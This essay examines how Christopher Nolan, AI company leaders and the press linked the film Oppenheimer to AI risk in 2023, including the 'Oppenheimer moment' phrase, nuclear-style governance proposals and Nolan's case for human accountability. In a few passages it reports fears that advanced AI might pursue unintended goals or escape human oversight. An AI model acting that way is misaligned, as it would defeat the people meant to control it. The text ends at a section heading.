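# How AI executives and filmmakers responded to the 2023 film Oppenheimer

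## The film and the AI debate of summer 2023

*Oppenheimer* is British-American director Christopher Nolan's film about J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967), the American physicist who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. It opened in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 July 2023. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT eight months earlier, and researchers, politicians and company heads were publicly debating how dangerous artificial intelligence might become. Nolan connected the two subjects in interviews, and technology executives and journalists took up his comparison or made their own. These interviews, posts, essays and press coverage ran from early July to late September.

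The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" caught on. It refers to the point when the makers of a powerful technology face their responsibility for its consequences, though the people who used it that summer did not all mean the same thing.

### The film

Nolan based his script on *American Prometheus*, the 2005 biography by Kai Bird and Martin J. Sherwin. He finished shooting in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot boom did not influence the script. His stated subject was nuclear weapons. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he told Mecklin (2023) that one of his teenage sons had doubted whether anyone still worried about them, and that he meant the film to restate the danger. AI does not come up in the interview.

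The film runs for three hours, cost $100 million and earned about $980 million worldwide. It later won seven Academy Awards, including Best Picture. Warner Bros. released *Barbie*, Greta Gerwig's comedy about the fashion doll, on the same day. The mismatch became a joke ("Barbenheimer") and then a reason to see both. In the United States and Canada, *Barbie* earned $162 million on its first weekend and *Oppenheimer* $82.4 million. Together they sold about 18.5 million tickets in those three days, and the pairing gave *Oppenheimer* a far larger audience than a film about a physicist's security clearance could have expected alone.

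NBCUniversal, the studio's parent company, used its news division to promote the film. Its *Christopher Nolan Tells the Story of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023) describes a New York screening on 15 July, for the anniversary of the first atomic test, after which Nolan joined a panel with Bird, the physicists Kip Thorne and Carlo Rovelli, and the current director of Los Alamos. NBC broadcast the conversation. The company had also made a companion documentary. At the Aspen Ideas Festival, the documentary's director and Bird related the story to the war in Ukraine, the pandemic and AI, so the film's promoters were already linking it to AI, among other current issues. The actors stopped promoting the film on 14 July, when their union went on strike.

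### Oppenheimer's life, and what the film takes from it

Oppenheimer studied at Harvard, Cambridge and Göttingen and built up theoretical physics at Berkeley in the 1930s, where he moved in left-wing circles that included communists. The FBI was watching him before he became director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme of 1942 to 1946 that built the atomic bomb. Many of his senior physicists had fled Nazi Germany and feared that the colleagues they had left behind would build one first.

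During the work, some physicists asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air and burn off the atmosphere. Nolan told Mecklin that they found "a small statistical possibility" of this, could not eliminate it on paper, and went ahead with the Trinity test of July 1945 anyway. He called it the most dramatic situation in the history of the world. The film's version is a little less alarming than Nolan's account. Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raises the fear, and further calculations almost entirely dispel it. One can conclude from the episode either that scientists gambled with every life on Earth or that they stopped to check the danger and then acted on a good answer.

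In August 1945 the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. The film shows Oppenheimer confessing his remorse to President Truman, who absolves him and is annoyed by him. In the closing scene he admits to Albert Einstein that the world-ending catastrophe they once feared, then thought averted, now seems inevitable. The historical Oppenheimer also acted on his remorse politically. He and other scientists pressed for atomic energy to be controlled by an international body with powers of inspection. Mecklin notes that the effort failed, at least in the short term.

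The hydrogen bomb, a fusion weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb, brought Oppenheimer into open conflict with his own government. In October 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired the General Advisory Committee when it advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against building the weapon. His position was less absolute than is popularly believed. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that he had signed an annex declaring that such a weapon "should never be produced", and that the text opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. But he also said that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent".

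He gave that testimony in 1954, at the hearing that Nolan builds much of the film around. A former congressional aide had told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and President Eisenhower had cut him off from secret information. Oppenheimer contested the decision, but after 19 days of hearings a panel refused to restore his security clearance, ending his government career. The Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the ruling to his association with progressive causes and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, not to any mishandling of secrets. In December 2022, seven months before the film opened, US Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, blamed "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". The film's villain is Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, whose private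 grudge drives the case.

Calling an AI executive an Oppenheimer is vague, because the name can stand for the gifted manager of a state weapons project, the man who accepted a tiny chance of ending the world, the builder with regrets, or the adviser whom the government punished for objecting.

### The bomb comparison before the film

None of the speakers in July 2023 had to invent the comparison. It had run through the AI debate since the spring.

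| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the open letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders propose an international agency for AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 18 July 2023 | The UN Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI |
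| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House; *Oppenheimer* opens |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks. The letter's examples of technologies that society has halted come from biology, such as human cloning, and it does not mention the atomic bomb.

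Nine days later, Akhil (2023) drew the nuclear parallel in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalling the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of June and July 1945. In them, Manhattan Project physicists urged the United States not to use the bomb to force Japan's surrender. They predicted an arms race and suggested alternatives such as a demonstration on an uninhabited island. Akhil asked readers how likely AI laboratories were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure. The analogy is gloomier than most of those made around the film, because these scientists, who did not include Oppenheimer, objected before the bomb was used and failed to prevent it.

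Hinton had spent decades working on neural networks, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer, saying that if a thing is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, but he had stopped saying this by May 2023.

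OpenAI's leaders used the nuclear comparison for a different purpose, to argue for international oversight. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever cited nuclear energy as a precedent for a technology whose risks the world cannot handle only by reacting. They wrote that the most ambitious AI projects would probably need "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The AI version would cover any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power, and smaller projects would be exempt. It could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. The three did not propose halting the work, because they argued that this would take something like a global surveillance regime and that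 even that might fail. Altman had spoken of Oppenheimer to reporters before.

Eight days later, the signatories of a one-sentence statement asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. Their concern was existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published seven weeks before the film opened, quotes Oppenheimer. In it, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, calls for the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before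 the bomb existed. It also cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI a threat to humanity's future, so many people were already worried before the film was shown.

One can accept some of these comparisons and reject others. The extinction statement is about the size of the possible harm, not who should be responsible for it. Hinton was talking about the temptations of research, while Altman and his colleagues were talking about an institution. Someone who thinks AI could be as destructive as a nuclear war may still doubt that inspectors could monitor it the way they monitor uranium.

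Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* that outsiders have some way of knowing who is working on nuclear weapons, whereas a company or a country could develop AI in secret. OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and energy use, which would partly address this problem. Training a very large model takes a great deal of both, so an agency might notice the attempt. Tracking would help much less after training, because anyone who has the finished model's files can copy them.

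### The week of the release

Three days before the film opened, the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, which Britain had called. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres (2023) said that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model, along with the agencies for civil aviation and climate science. He said that governing AI would be hard because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could cross the world "leaving very little trace".

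According to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone, including his own, and should build the capacity to test those companies' systems. Ghana's representative, Harold Adlai Agyeman, compared AI directly to atomic power, whose history, he said, showed that one state's search for military dominance only drives others to cancel the advantage. His comparison concerned the arms race and did not address the conscience of the bomb's inventor.

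On 21 July President Joe Biden received seven executives at the White House to announce what their companies had promised. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has Brockman, not Altman, there for OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out eight promises:

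- to test systems before release, partly with independent experts
- to share information about risks with governments and one another
- to guard unreleased model weights against theft
- to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- to develop ways of marking AI-generated content
- to publish what their systems can and cannot do
- to research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

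Weights are the numbers that make a model work. Publishing them, known as open release, lets anyone run or change the model. The companies agreed to publish weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. That spring, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked within days of its release to researchers.

In his six-minute *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) used social media as his cautionary example and did not mention the atomic bomb. He called the companies' voluntary commitments "a promising step" and said that new laws and oversight would have to follow. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments therefore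 did not apply to the products people were using that summer.

OpenAI's leaders had described voluntary steps by companies as a first stage toward an inspection agency. The White House commitments had no inspector, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues later did some of this monitoring from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. By then 16 companies had signed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, with an average of 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. These scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct, since a company that protected its weights well but didn't publish how would score zero on that commitment, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

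Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, wrote about his own version of the Oppenheimer moment that July, and Palantir joined the commitments in September 2023. The company, which is not a frontier lab, also scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues think this promise is a poor fit for companies that largely do not develop models.

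## Nolan's report that AI researchers spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment"

Nolan helped to link the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to AI by telling interviewers in July and August 2023 that AI researchers used it about themselves. He presented it as their judgement and never said who they were.

The phrase predates the film's publicity. Quartz credits its first use for AI to the American software engineer Alan Cooper, who gave a talk called "The Oppenheimer Moment" in Australia in February 2018. Cooper was describing regret, the moment "when you realize that your best intentions were subverted". In June 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who like Cooper is not an AI researcher, used it to warn of an alien intelligence that would become more powerful and dangerous than humans.

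### Two interviews from the spring

In at least two long interviews that spring, Nolan did not mention researchers using the phrase. One was with Maria Streshinsky of *WIRED*, who had been hearing people compare the present to the mid-1940s "over and over". She had just attended the TED conference in Vancouver, where many of the speakers in a session on generative AI brought up the atomic bomb or nuclear weapons. The last of them, a technologist who had grown up in Los Alamos, argued that only better AI weapons could keep world order.

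When Streshinsky put this to him, Nolan said the two technologies were "not the same", but that the bomb was the best analogy for the dangers of "unthinkingly unleashing a new technology on the world". He also thought the bomb was "in a class of its own" among the technologies that have changed and endangered the world. He then talked about AI for some time but did not report that anyone working on it compared themselves to Oppenheimer. The interview was out by 21 June, when Paul (2023) covered it in *Christopher Nolan draws parallels between AI and Oppenheimer in recent interview*. The headline doesn't mention that Streshinsky had raised the parallel.

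The other was the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* interview, in which AI does not come up. Mecklin spoke to Nolan in mid-May, at the studio where Nolan was editing, but the interview appeared on 17 July, two days after Nolan had talked about AI to an audience in New York. Because of that timing, he can seem to have told two audiences different things in the same week.

Mecklin's questions were about nuclear weapons, although Nolan could have brought up AI in answering some of them. Mecklin asked how the public might respond to the film and how it felt to release it while Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons. Nolan answered the second question by talking about the bomb. He said that comparing yields and death tolls during his research had led him, for a time, to see nuclear weapons as more ordinary armaments, and that he had come to think seeing them this way was the real danger.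 He was most frightened by talk of smaller "tactical" weapons as an acceptable option, which he said he heard from both sides of politics. He thought a nuclear war was far more likely to begin that way than through bombers receiving a wrong signal.

He did tell Mecklin that nobody can withdraw knowledge once it is out. People often make this point about AI, but in May he applied it only to the bomb. He had used the idea in his previous film, *Tenet*, whose dialogue refers to Oppenheimer.

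Nolan did not bring up AI himself in either conversation, but by mid-July he was doing so. He may have heard the phrase from researchers in between, or he may have already known it and not thought to mention it. He has not said when he first heard it.

### The remark and its versions

Nolan gave the earliest version around 13 July, in an interview with Fox News Digital. Thayer's *'Oppenheimer' director Christopher Nolan says AI in film carries ‘responsibilities’* quotes him starting to say that the AI researchers he talks to "see this as their", then correcting himself to say that they "refer to it as the Oppenheimer moment". The correction turned what would have been his description of their attitude into a claim about the words they use, which he repeated in most later versions.

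The best-known version of Nolan's report comes from the New York screening at the Whitby Hotel on 15 July. Chuck Todd, the host of NBC's *Meet the Press*, moderated the discussion afterwards. Cranz (2023) attended and covered the event for the Verge in *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley*. The audience was a few reporters and mostly scientists, who chuckled at the film's jokes about physicists' egos.

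Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as the understanding of quantum physics advanced. Nolan said he hoped so and brought up AI himself as an example. According to Den of Geek's *We Are Living in an ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ Thanks to AI Development*, he said the leading AI researchers he talked to "literally refer to this as their 'Oppenheimer moment'". He said they were looking to Oppenheimer's story to ask what responsibilities scientists have when their technologies may have unintended consequences.

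Todd asked whether Silicon Valley was really thinking that way. "They say that they do," Nolan replied, and chuckled. Den of Geek's reporter wrote that more than a few people in the room chuckled with him. Nolan said it was helpful that the subject was at least "in the conversation", and he hoped the thinking would continue. He didn't think Oppenheimer's story offered easy answers, but he thought it could serve as a cautionary tale. In *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own “Oppenheimer Moment”*, Weiss also reports that Nolan hoped it would make people "take a breath" and ask who is accountable, which was the lesson he most wanted technology companies to take from the film.

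The next morning, NBC aired excerpts, including Nolan's remark at the preview, on its Sunday politics programme *Meet the Press*. NBC News had announced the excerpts in *EXCLUSIVE INTERVIEWS WITH SENS. TAMMY DUCKWORTH & DAN SULLIVAN*, alongside interviews with the two senators and the national security adviser.

Page and Daniel report in *Christopher Nolan and the ‘Oppenheimer’ cast discuss the atomic bomb* that Nolan repeated the remark to CNN before the film opened. He made it again on the *PBS NewsHour* on 21 July, and PBS's *Christopher Nolan on 'Oppenheimer' and the responsibility of technology creators* transcribes the interview. Michigan Public's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'* summarises his 14 August interview on NPR's *Fresh Air*, where he also made the remark. The five versions differ in whom he cites and what he says they are asking.

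| Date (2023) | Occasion | Whom Nolan cites | What they want to learn from Oppenheimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 July | Fox News Digital (Thayer) | "A lot of the AI researchers I talk to" | What people could have done differently, and what creators are responsible for |
| 15 July | New York panel (Den of Geek) | "the leading researchers in the field of A.I." | The responsibilities of scientists whose work may have unintended consequences |
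| Before 21 July | CNN (Page and Daniel) | "A lot of the scientists" and of "the people who work in the tech sector" | How science, technology, government and society should relate to one another |
| 21 July | *PBS NewsHour* (PBS) | "the leading A.I. researchers" | The role and responsibility of a technology's creator |
| 14 August | NPR's *Fresh Air* (Michigan Public) | "A lot of the researchers in AI" | The responsibilities of a researcher whose work may have unintended consequences |

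In every version, Nolan leaves the people unnamed and says they apply Oppenheimer's name to their own situation and look to his life for guidance. He called them "leading" researchers at the panel and on PBS, but elsewhere only "a lot of" researchers, and for CNN he widened the group to the technology sector in general. "The leading researchers", with the definite article, suggests something close to a shared view at the top of the field, while "a lot of the researchers I talk to" claims much less because it depends on whom Nolan meets.

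The CNN version also differs from the other four, which are about the inventor's conscience. There, the researchers want to know how science and government should deal with each other, a question closer to what occupied Oppenheimer after 1945.

"Unintended consequences" is an odd phrase to take from the story of the atomic bomb, because the bomb did what its makers built it to do. In a radio interview with Brian Kilmeade the day before the film opened, carried by Truth Network, Nolan said that it was "not a story about naivete" and that physicists so brilliant must have known where their work could lead. Some of them had predicted the consequences they did not want, above all the arms race. The phrase better fits an AI company that releases a chatbot and then finds people using it for fraud.

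With the actors on strike, Nolan was doing much of the film's publicity himself, so the campaign relied more on what he said than it usually would on a director. He did not make the "Oppenheimer moment" remark in every interview, however. In his interview with Kilmeade, Kilmeade did not ask about AI and Nolan did not bring it up. When Kilmeade asked about the strike, Nolan talked about how studios pay writers and actors, although he had linked the same dispute to AI at the panel five days earlier.

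His tone also changed. On PBS, Jeffrey Brown asked whether he worried that history was repeating itself, and Nolan said he took "some comfort" in learning that researchers spoke of their Oppenheimer moment. A few days earlier, he had laughed when Todd asked whether Silicon Valley meant it. He didn't express alarm in either answer, and the two are consistent if he thought that talking about responsibility was better than ignoring it but doubted that the talk would change much.

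Den of Geek's report gives a good reason to take little comfort from the comparison. Oppenheimer was keenly aware of the danger, worked on a far more regulated project than today's AI companies run, and could argue from a position in government, yet he could not prevent the arms race. If researchers do see themselves in him, they have noticed a problem, but they may not act differently, and acting differently might not be enough.

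### From remark to headline

The press soon presented the researchers' phrase as Nolan's own view. Several outlets took their quotations from the trade paper *Variety*, whose headline survives in a reprint, *‘Terrifying Possibilities’ as AI Reaches ‘Oppenheimer Moment’* (2023). Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’* went further by attributing the claim to him. It opens by reporting that Nolan said the technology was reaching its Oppenheimer moment, but several paragraphs down it quotes him as saying that researchers call this *their* Oppenheimer moment.

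Nolan used the phrase for researchers asking what they are responsible for, but the headlines applied it to the technology, which suggests that AI is about to become as destructive as the bomb. Nolan had told *WIRED* that he did not think the two were equal. Den of Geek quoted his exchange with Todd in full, but its headline still attributed to him the words "We Are Living in an 'Oppenheimer Moment.'"

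News outlets also changed what Nolan had called "terrifying". At the panel, he had complained that companies talk about algorithms to avoid responsibility for what the algorithms do. He said it was terrifying that people might do the same with AI, particularly once AI was part of nuclear defence. On 18 July the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported him as warning that the AI boom itself was "terrifying", while Euronews applied the word to AI's influence in Hollywood. Quartz described the scientists in his CNN remark as petrified that AI might get out of hand, where Nolan had said they "worry". It then merged that remark with the panel, which it dated to 17 July.

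The French news agency AFP also interviewed Nolan. Inquirer published the interview on 20 July as *‘Oppenheimer’ a warning to world on AI, says director Christopher Nolan* (2023), a headline that presents the film itself as the warning. Yet Nolan had told Mecklin that he does not make films to send a message, and he said on PBS that he was trying to give the audience "a thrill ride".

The headlines had some basis. Nolan called the story a cautionary tale, and he told the New York audience that "we're doomed" if people can treat an AI system as separate from whoever programs and uses it. It would have been fair to report that he was warning about AI, but he had not said that AI was reaching an Oppenheimer moment.

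Copying also changed the quotation. Cranz, Weiss and Den of Geek, who all covered the panel in person, have Nolan saying that researchers look to "his story", meaning Oppenheimer's. The articles that follow *Variety* have "history", which sounds almost the same but drops the reference to Oppenheimer. Another apparent error reversed Nolan's meaning. Den of Geek has him pointing to the physicists beside him and saying that they all know what an algorithm is, unlike people in his own business. *Variety* has him saying "these guys don't know what an algorithm is". Den of Geek's version is more likely to be right, since it explains the gesture and fits the contrast that follows.

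The articles that copied *Variety*'s wording all omit "They say that they do", so their readers saw the researchers' self-description without Nolan's doubts about it. TechRadar has since used the shortened remark as a "quote of the day", with "history" in place of "his story" and still without naming the researchers.

### Whether researchers really said it

Nolan named no AI researcher in any of these interviews. In November 2023, he gave the *Atlantic* another long interview about technology, *Christopher Nolan on the Promise and Peril of Technology* (Andersen, 2023). Asked why he had not yet made a film about AI, Nolan replied that his brother had covered the subject in two television series and that Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* "says everything there is to say" about it. He did not mention any researchers or an Oppenheimer moment.

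His report is still believable. Streshinsky had heard the comparison repeatedly before Nolan made the remark, and a press account from July described Anthropic staff likening themselves to Oppenheimer, though it did not name them either. But Nolan was poorly placed to judge how common the idea was. Because he had directed the film, anyone working on AI who met him in 2023 had an obvious reason to mention Oppenheimer. A researcher who thought the comparison silly had less reason to seek him out, and might have been too polite to tell him so.

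Statements that researchers made under their own names are a better test of Nolan's report, and they show that researchers were divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who had stopped quoting Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark by the time he left Google, comes closest to Nolan's description. His change of mind fits that of a scientist facing up to his responsibility. But there is no sign that he used Nolan's phrase that summer or that the two men had spoken.

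Yoshua Bengio expressed regret more openly. At the end of May, Fortune reported that he had told the BBC he felt "lost" over the direction AI was taking. He had also signed the extinction statement, which mentioned nuclear war, but he does not appear to have said publicly in the months around the film's release that he saw himself in Oppenheimer.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected the fear on which the comparison depends. In June he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He also told the BBC that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it", as quoted by TechSpot. On that view there will be no Oppenheimer moment, because engineers would find the danger in time and stop. But his rule works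 only if builders recognise the danger before it is too late and no rival gives them a reason to continue. Fear of a German bomb kept many physicists at Los Alamos working on a weapon they knew to be dangerous.

LeCun was not alone. Two days before the film opened, Taylor reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (2023) that more than 1,300 people had signed a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told ABC News that much of the talk of extinction was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". Her comment, republished in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023), came out on the film's opening day. These critics were answering the extinction warnings, not Nolan's remarks about accountability. Someone could agree with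 them and still think, as Nolan did, that AI researchers have a good deal to answer for.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, did not compare the bomb with AI when he reviewed the film on his blog in August, although he had been working on AI himself. Filan (2023) introduced him on a podcast that April as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, and he wrote the review, *Long-awaited Shtetl-Optimized Barbenheimer post!*, while travelling to a workshop on large language models. He complains that the film leaves out most of the scientific turning points and Oppenheimer's anger over Nagasaki, and he thinks it absurd that Oppenheimer travels to Princeton to have Einstein check the calculation about igniting the atmosphere.

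In a later post, *Palate cleanser*, Aaronson told readers he had been planning to write about the history of the bomb and its possible lessons for AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, had just published a post on that subject, and Aaronson said he might still write his own. So at least two researchers thought the history worth studying for what it could teach AI developers, which is part of what Nolan described, but neither example shows anyone calling the present an Oppenheimer moment.

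The fullest statement by a named researcher came from Michael Nielsen, a scientist who had worked on AI and, in 1997 and 1998, at Los Alamos, though not on weapons. He spoke before a private screening of the film to an audience that included many people working on AI, and published his remarks on 30 August as *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023). He writes that people who work on AI while deeply worried about its risks seem to be in a situation "akin to participants in the Manhattan Project". His remarks give the comparison some content, but they cannot confirm what Nolan had heard by July, because they were published weeks after Nolan's remark and the film became public.

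Nielsen had recently met a senior person at a well-known AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 percent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, they replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen called this an unusually stark version of a conversation he had had several times. Some people's justifications seemed to him carefully thought out, but too many seemed self-serving or self-deceiving. If he is right, a researcher can believe the danger is enormous, know the Oppenheimer story well, and keep working on AI for ordinary reasons.

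Nielsen suggested that his listeners first try to understand how different participants had reasoned at the time, rather than simply condemn the bomb's makers. This meant setting aside the later arguments that the bomb saved lives or that nuclear deterrence has kept the peace, which he thought had played little or no part in most participants' early thinking. For further reading he recommended Oppenheimer's farewell speech at Los Alamos and a memoir by Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the project before the bomb was finished. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" tends to hide the option of leaving while the work is still going on. Nielsen did not tell the AI researchers in his audience to quit. He said that the request to connect the Manhattan Project with AI had made him surprisingly uncomfortable, and that he was not yet confident about which choices to recommend.

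## Nolan's own view of AI: accountability, and doubts about nuclear-style control

Nolan thought people were using AI to avoid responsibility for their decisions. He also told the *Guardian* that the world could not easily police AI the way it polices nuclear weapons.

### Who answers for the machine

Nolan's word for what he wanted was accountability. He meant that the people who build or deploy a system should answer for what it does, and that nobody should treat the system itself as the responsible party. He argued this most fully at the New York panel, and Den of Geek has the most complete account of what he said. The argument goes roughly like this:

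1. For 15 years companies have talked about "algorithms" with little idea of what an algorithm is, and people in the film business do it because they don't want to take responsibility for the results.
2. People can use AI as an excuse in the same way.
3. AI is going into defence systems, and will eventually be in charge of nuclear weapons.
4. If we let people say that the AI is a separate entity from whoever programs it and puts it to use, "then we're doomed".
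5. So we have to hold people accountable for what they do with their tools.

The opening complaint would apply to a streaming service that blames its algorithm for burying a film, since its own staff chose what the program should maximise. Nolan had made the same point to *WIRED* that spring. SlashFilm's *Christopher Nolan Says Oppenheimer Is A 'Cautionary Tale' For AI Researchers* quotes him as saying that companies turn to algorithms, and lately to AI, as "a means of evading responsibility". The claim that they don't understand the word "algorithm" matters less, because an executive can know exactly how one works and still use it to avoid responsibility.

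Taken literally, his prediction about nuclear weapons is the weakest step in his argument. No nuclear power has announced that it will let AI decide on a launch, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. But the argument still holds if a human has the final say, because an officer who approves a strike on a system's recommendation can blame the system almost as easily as one who had no part in the choice.

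Nolan said that doom would follow if people didn't hold one another accountable, but he didn't predict that they would fail to do so. He also said that there was no safety without accountability, but not that accountability would be enough to keep anyone safe.

Much of the press coverage left out the condition in Nolan's warning. GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI* uses *Variety*'s wording, which omits the "if". The sentence begins "To say that that is a separate entity" and still ends with "then we're doomed", so the warning is no longer conditional. Rolling Stone UK printed the same version. A careful reader could work out what he meant, especially from GameSpot's article, which keeps his next remark, about accountability, although the headline doesn't mention it. Quartz ended the quotation at "nuclear weapons", before the condition, so its readers learned that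 Nolan found AI terrifying and expected it to run the nuclear arsenal.

Even with the "if" restored, Nolan's argument doesn't settle how to divide blame when several parties are involved. He spoke of the person "wielding, programming, putting that A.I. into use", as though this were one person. In a weapons system it could easily be three organisations: a company that trains the model, a contractor that builds it into targeting software, and a military unit that relies on it. Nolan's rule stops them from blaming the machine, but each can still blame the other two.

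Accountability also requires someone to enforce it. According to SlashFilm, Nolan told *WIRED* that the technology industry is underregulated partly because legislators don't understand its products. He also cited Oppenheimer's belief that the scientists, as the experts, had to work out how to regulate the bomb's power after the war. Lawmakers who don't understand a technology depend on advice from the people they need to regulate. Oppenheimer's career shows another difficulty, since the government stopped listening to him once it disliked his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

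### The Hollywood strikes

Nolan applied the same principle to his own industry. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May 2023, and the actors had joined them the day before the panel. AI was a main issue for both unions, which feared studios would use it to write scripts or imitate performers. Nolan said he didn't want to turn the conversation to the labour disputes, but added that the arguments over AI "all ultimately boil down to the same thing", by which he meant accountability.

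On this view, a producer who replaces a writer with a program has made a choice and should have to defend it, rather than blame the technology for the lost job. SlashFilm reports that Nolan also walked a picket line with his brother Jonathan, a screenwriter, and told the BBC that he would not start another film until the strike was over.

Nolan's own union, the Directors Guild of America, was not on strike. It had reached a deal with the studios in early June, which Prakash (2023) reported in *‘A.I. is not a person’* as AI was becoming a flashpoint for the striking writers. The headline's phrase is very close to Nolan's argument. If AI is not a person, it can't take over a director's duties, which was the guild's main interest, and it can't take the blame for a bad decision.

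Accountability is much easier to arrange on a film set than in a missile command. On a set, the producer is identifiable and bound by a contract, and the harm is usually reversible. The people affected can refuse to work, and a union can bargain over AI before the studio uses it, whereas people living near a military target have no such agreement with the army aiming at them.

### People who fear the AI itself

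In 2023, Nolan told *WIRED* that the biggest danger was our habit of giving AI godlike qualities, because it lets us avoid responsibility. Many of the researchers who signed the extinction statement feared instead that an advanced AI might pursue goals nobody had intended and that its makers might be unable to stop it.

These two fears are compatible, because whether a system can act against its makers' wishes is a factual question, while who should answer for the damage is a moral and legal one. The law in many places makes a dog's owner pay when the dog bites someone, without treating the bite as the owner's own act. Similarly, one could believe that AI may slip out of human control and still blame the company that released it. AI agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions are now ordinary products, so companies have many opportunities to say that an agent acted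 on its own.

The disagreement is about timing. Holding people to account usually means punishing them or making them pay damages after something has gone wrong, in the hope that the threat makes them careful beforehand. Penalties would be useless after human extinction, so people who take that possibility seriously want limits on what companies may build in the first place. Nolan's idea of accountability could include such limits, but he didn't spell out what it would require of a company before it released a system.

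Writers were still having this argument in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) counts his resignation among the events that brought safety fears back into the news, and argues that talk of superintelligent entities escaping human oversight will "misdirect public concern" and get in the way of good law. Nolan's complaint about godlike machines was much the same. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) thinks that the public should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, Galbraith (2026) asks whether companies that warn about the risks of their own models should have to deal with those risks. His title accepts that AI might be deadly but, like Nolan,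 doesn't blame the machine.

### Why he doubted nuclear-style control

Nolan made his other argument in an interview the *Guardian* printed on 22 July, the day after the film opened. By then OpenAI's leaders had proposed their nuclear-style inspection agency, and the UN Security Council had met on AI.

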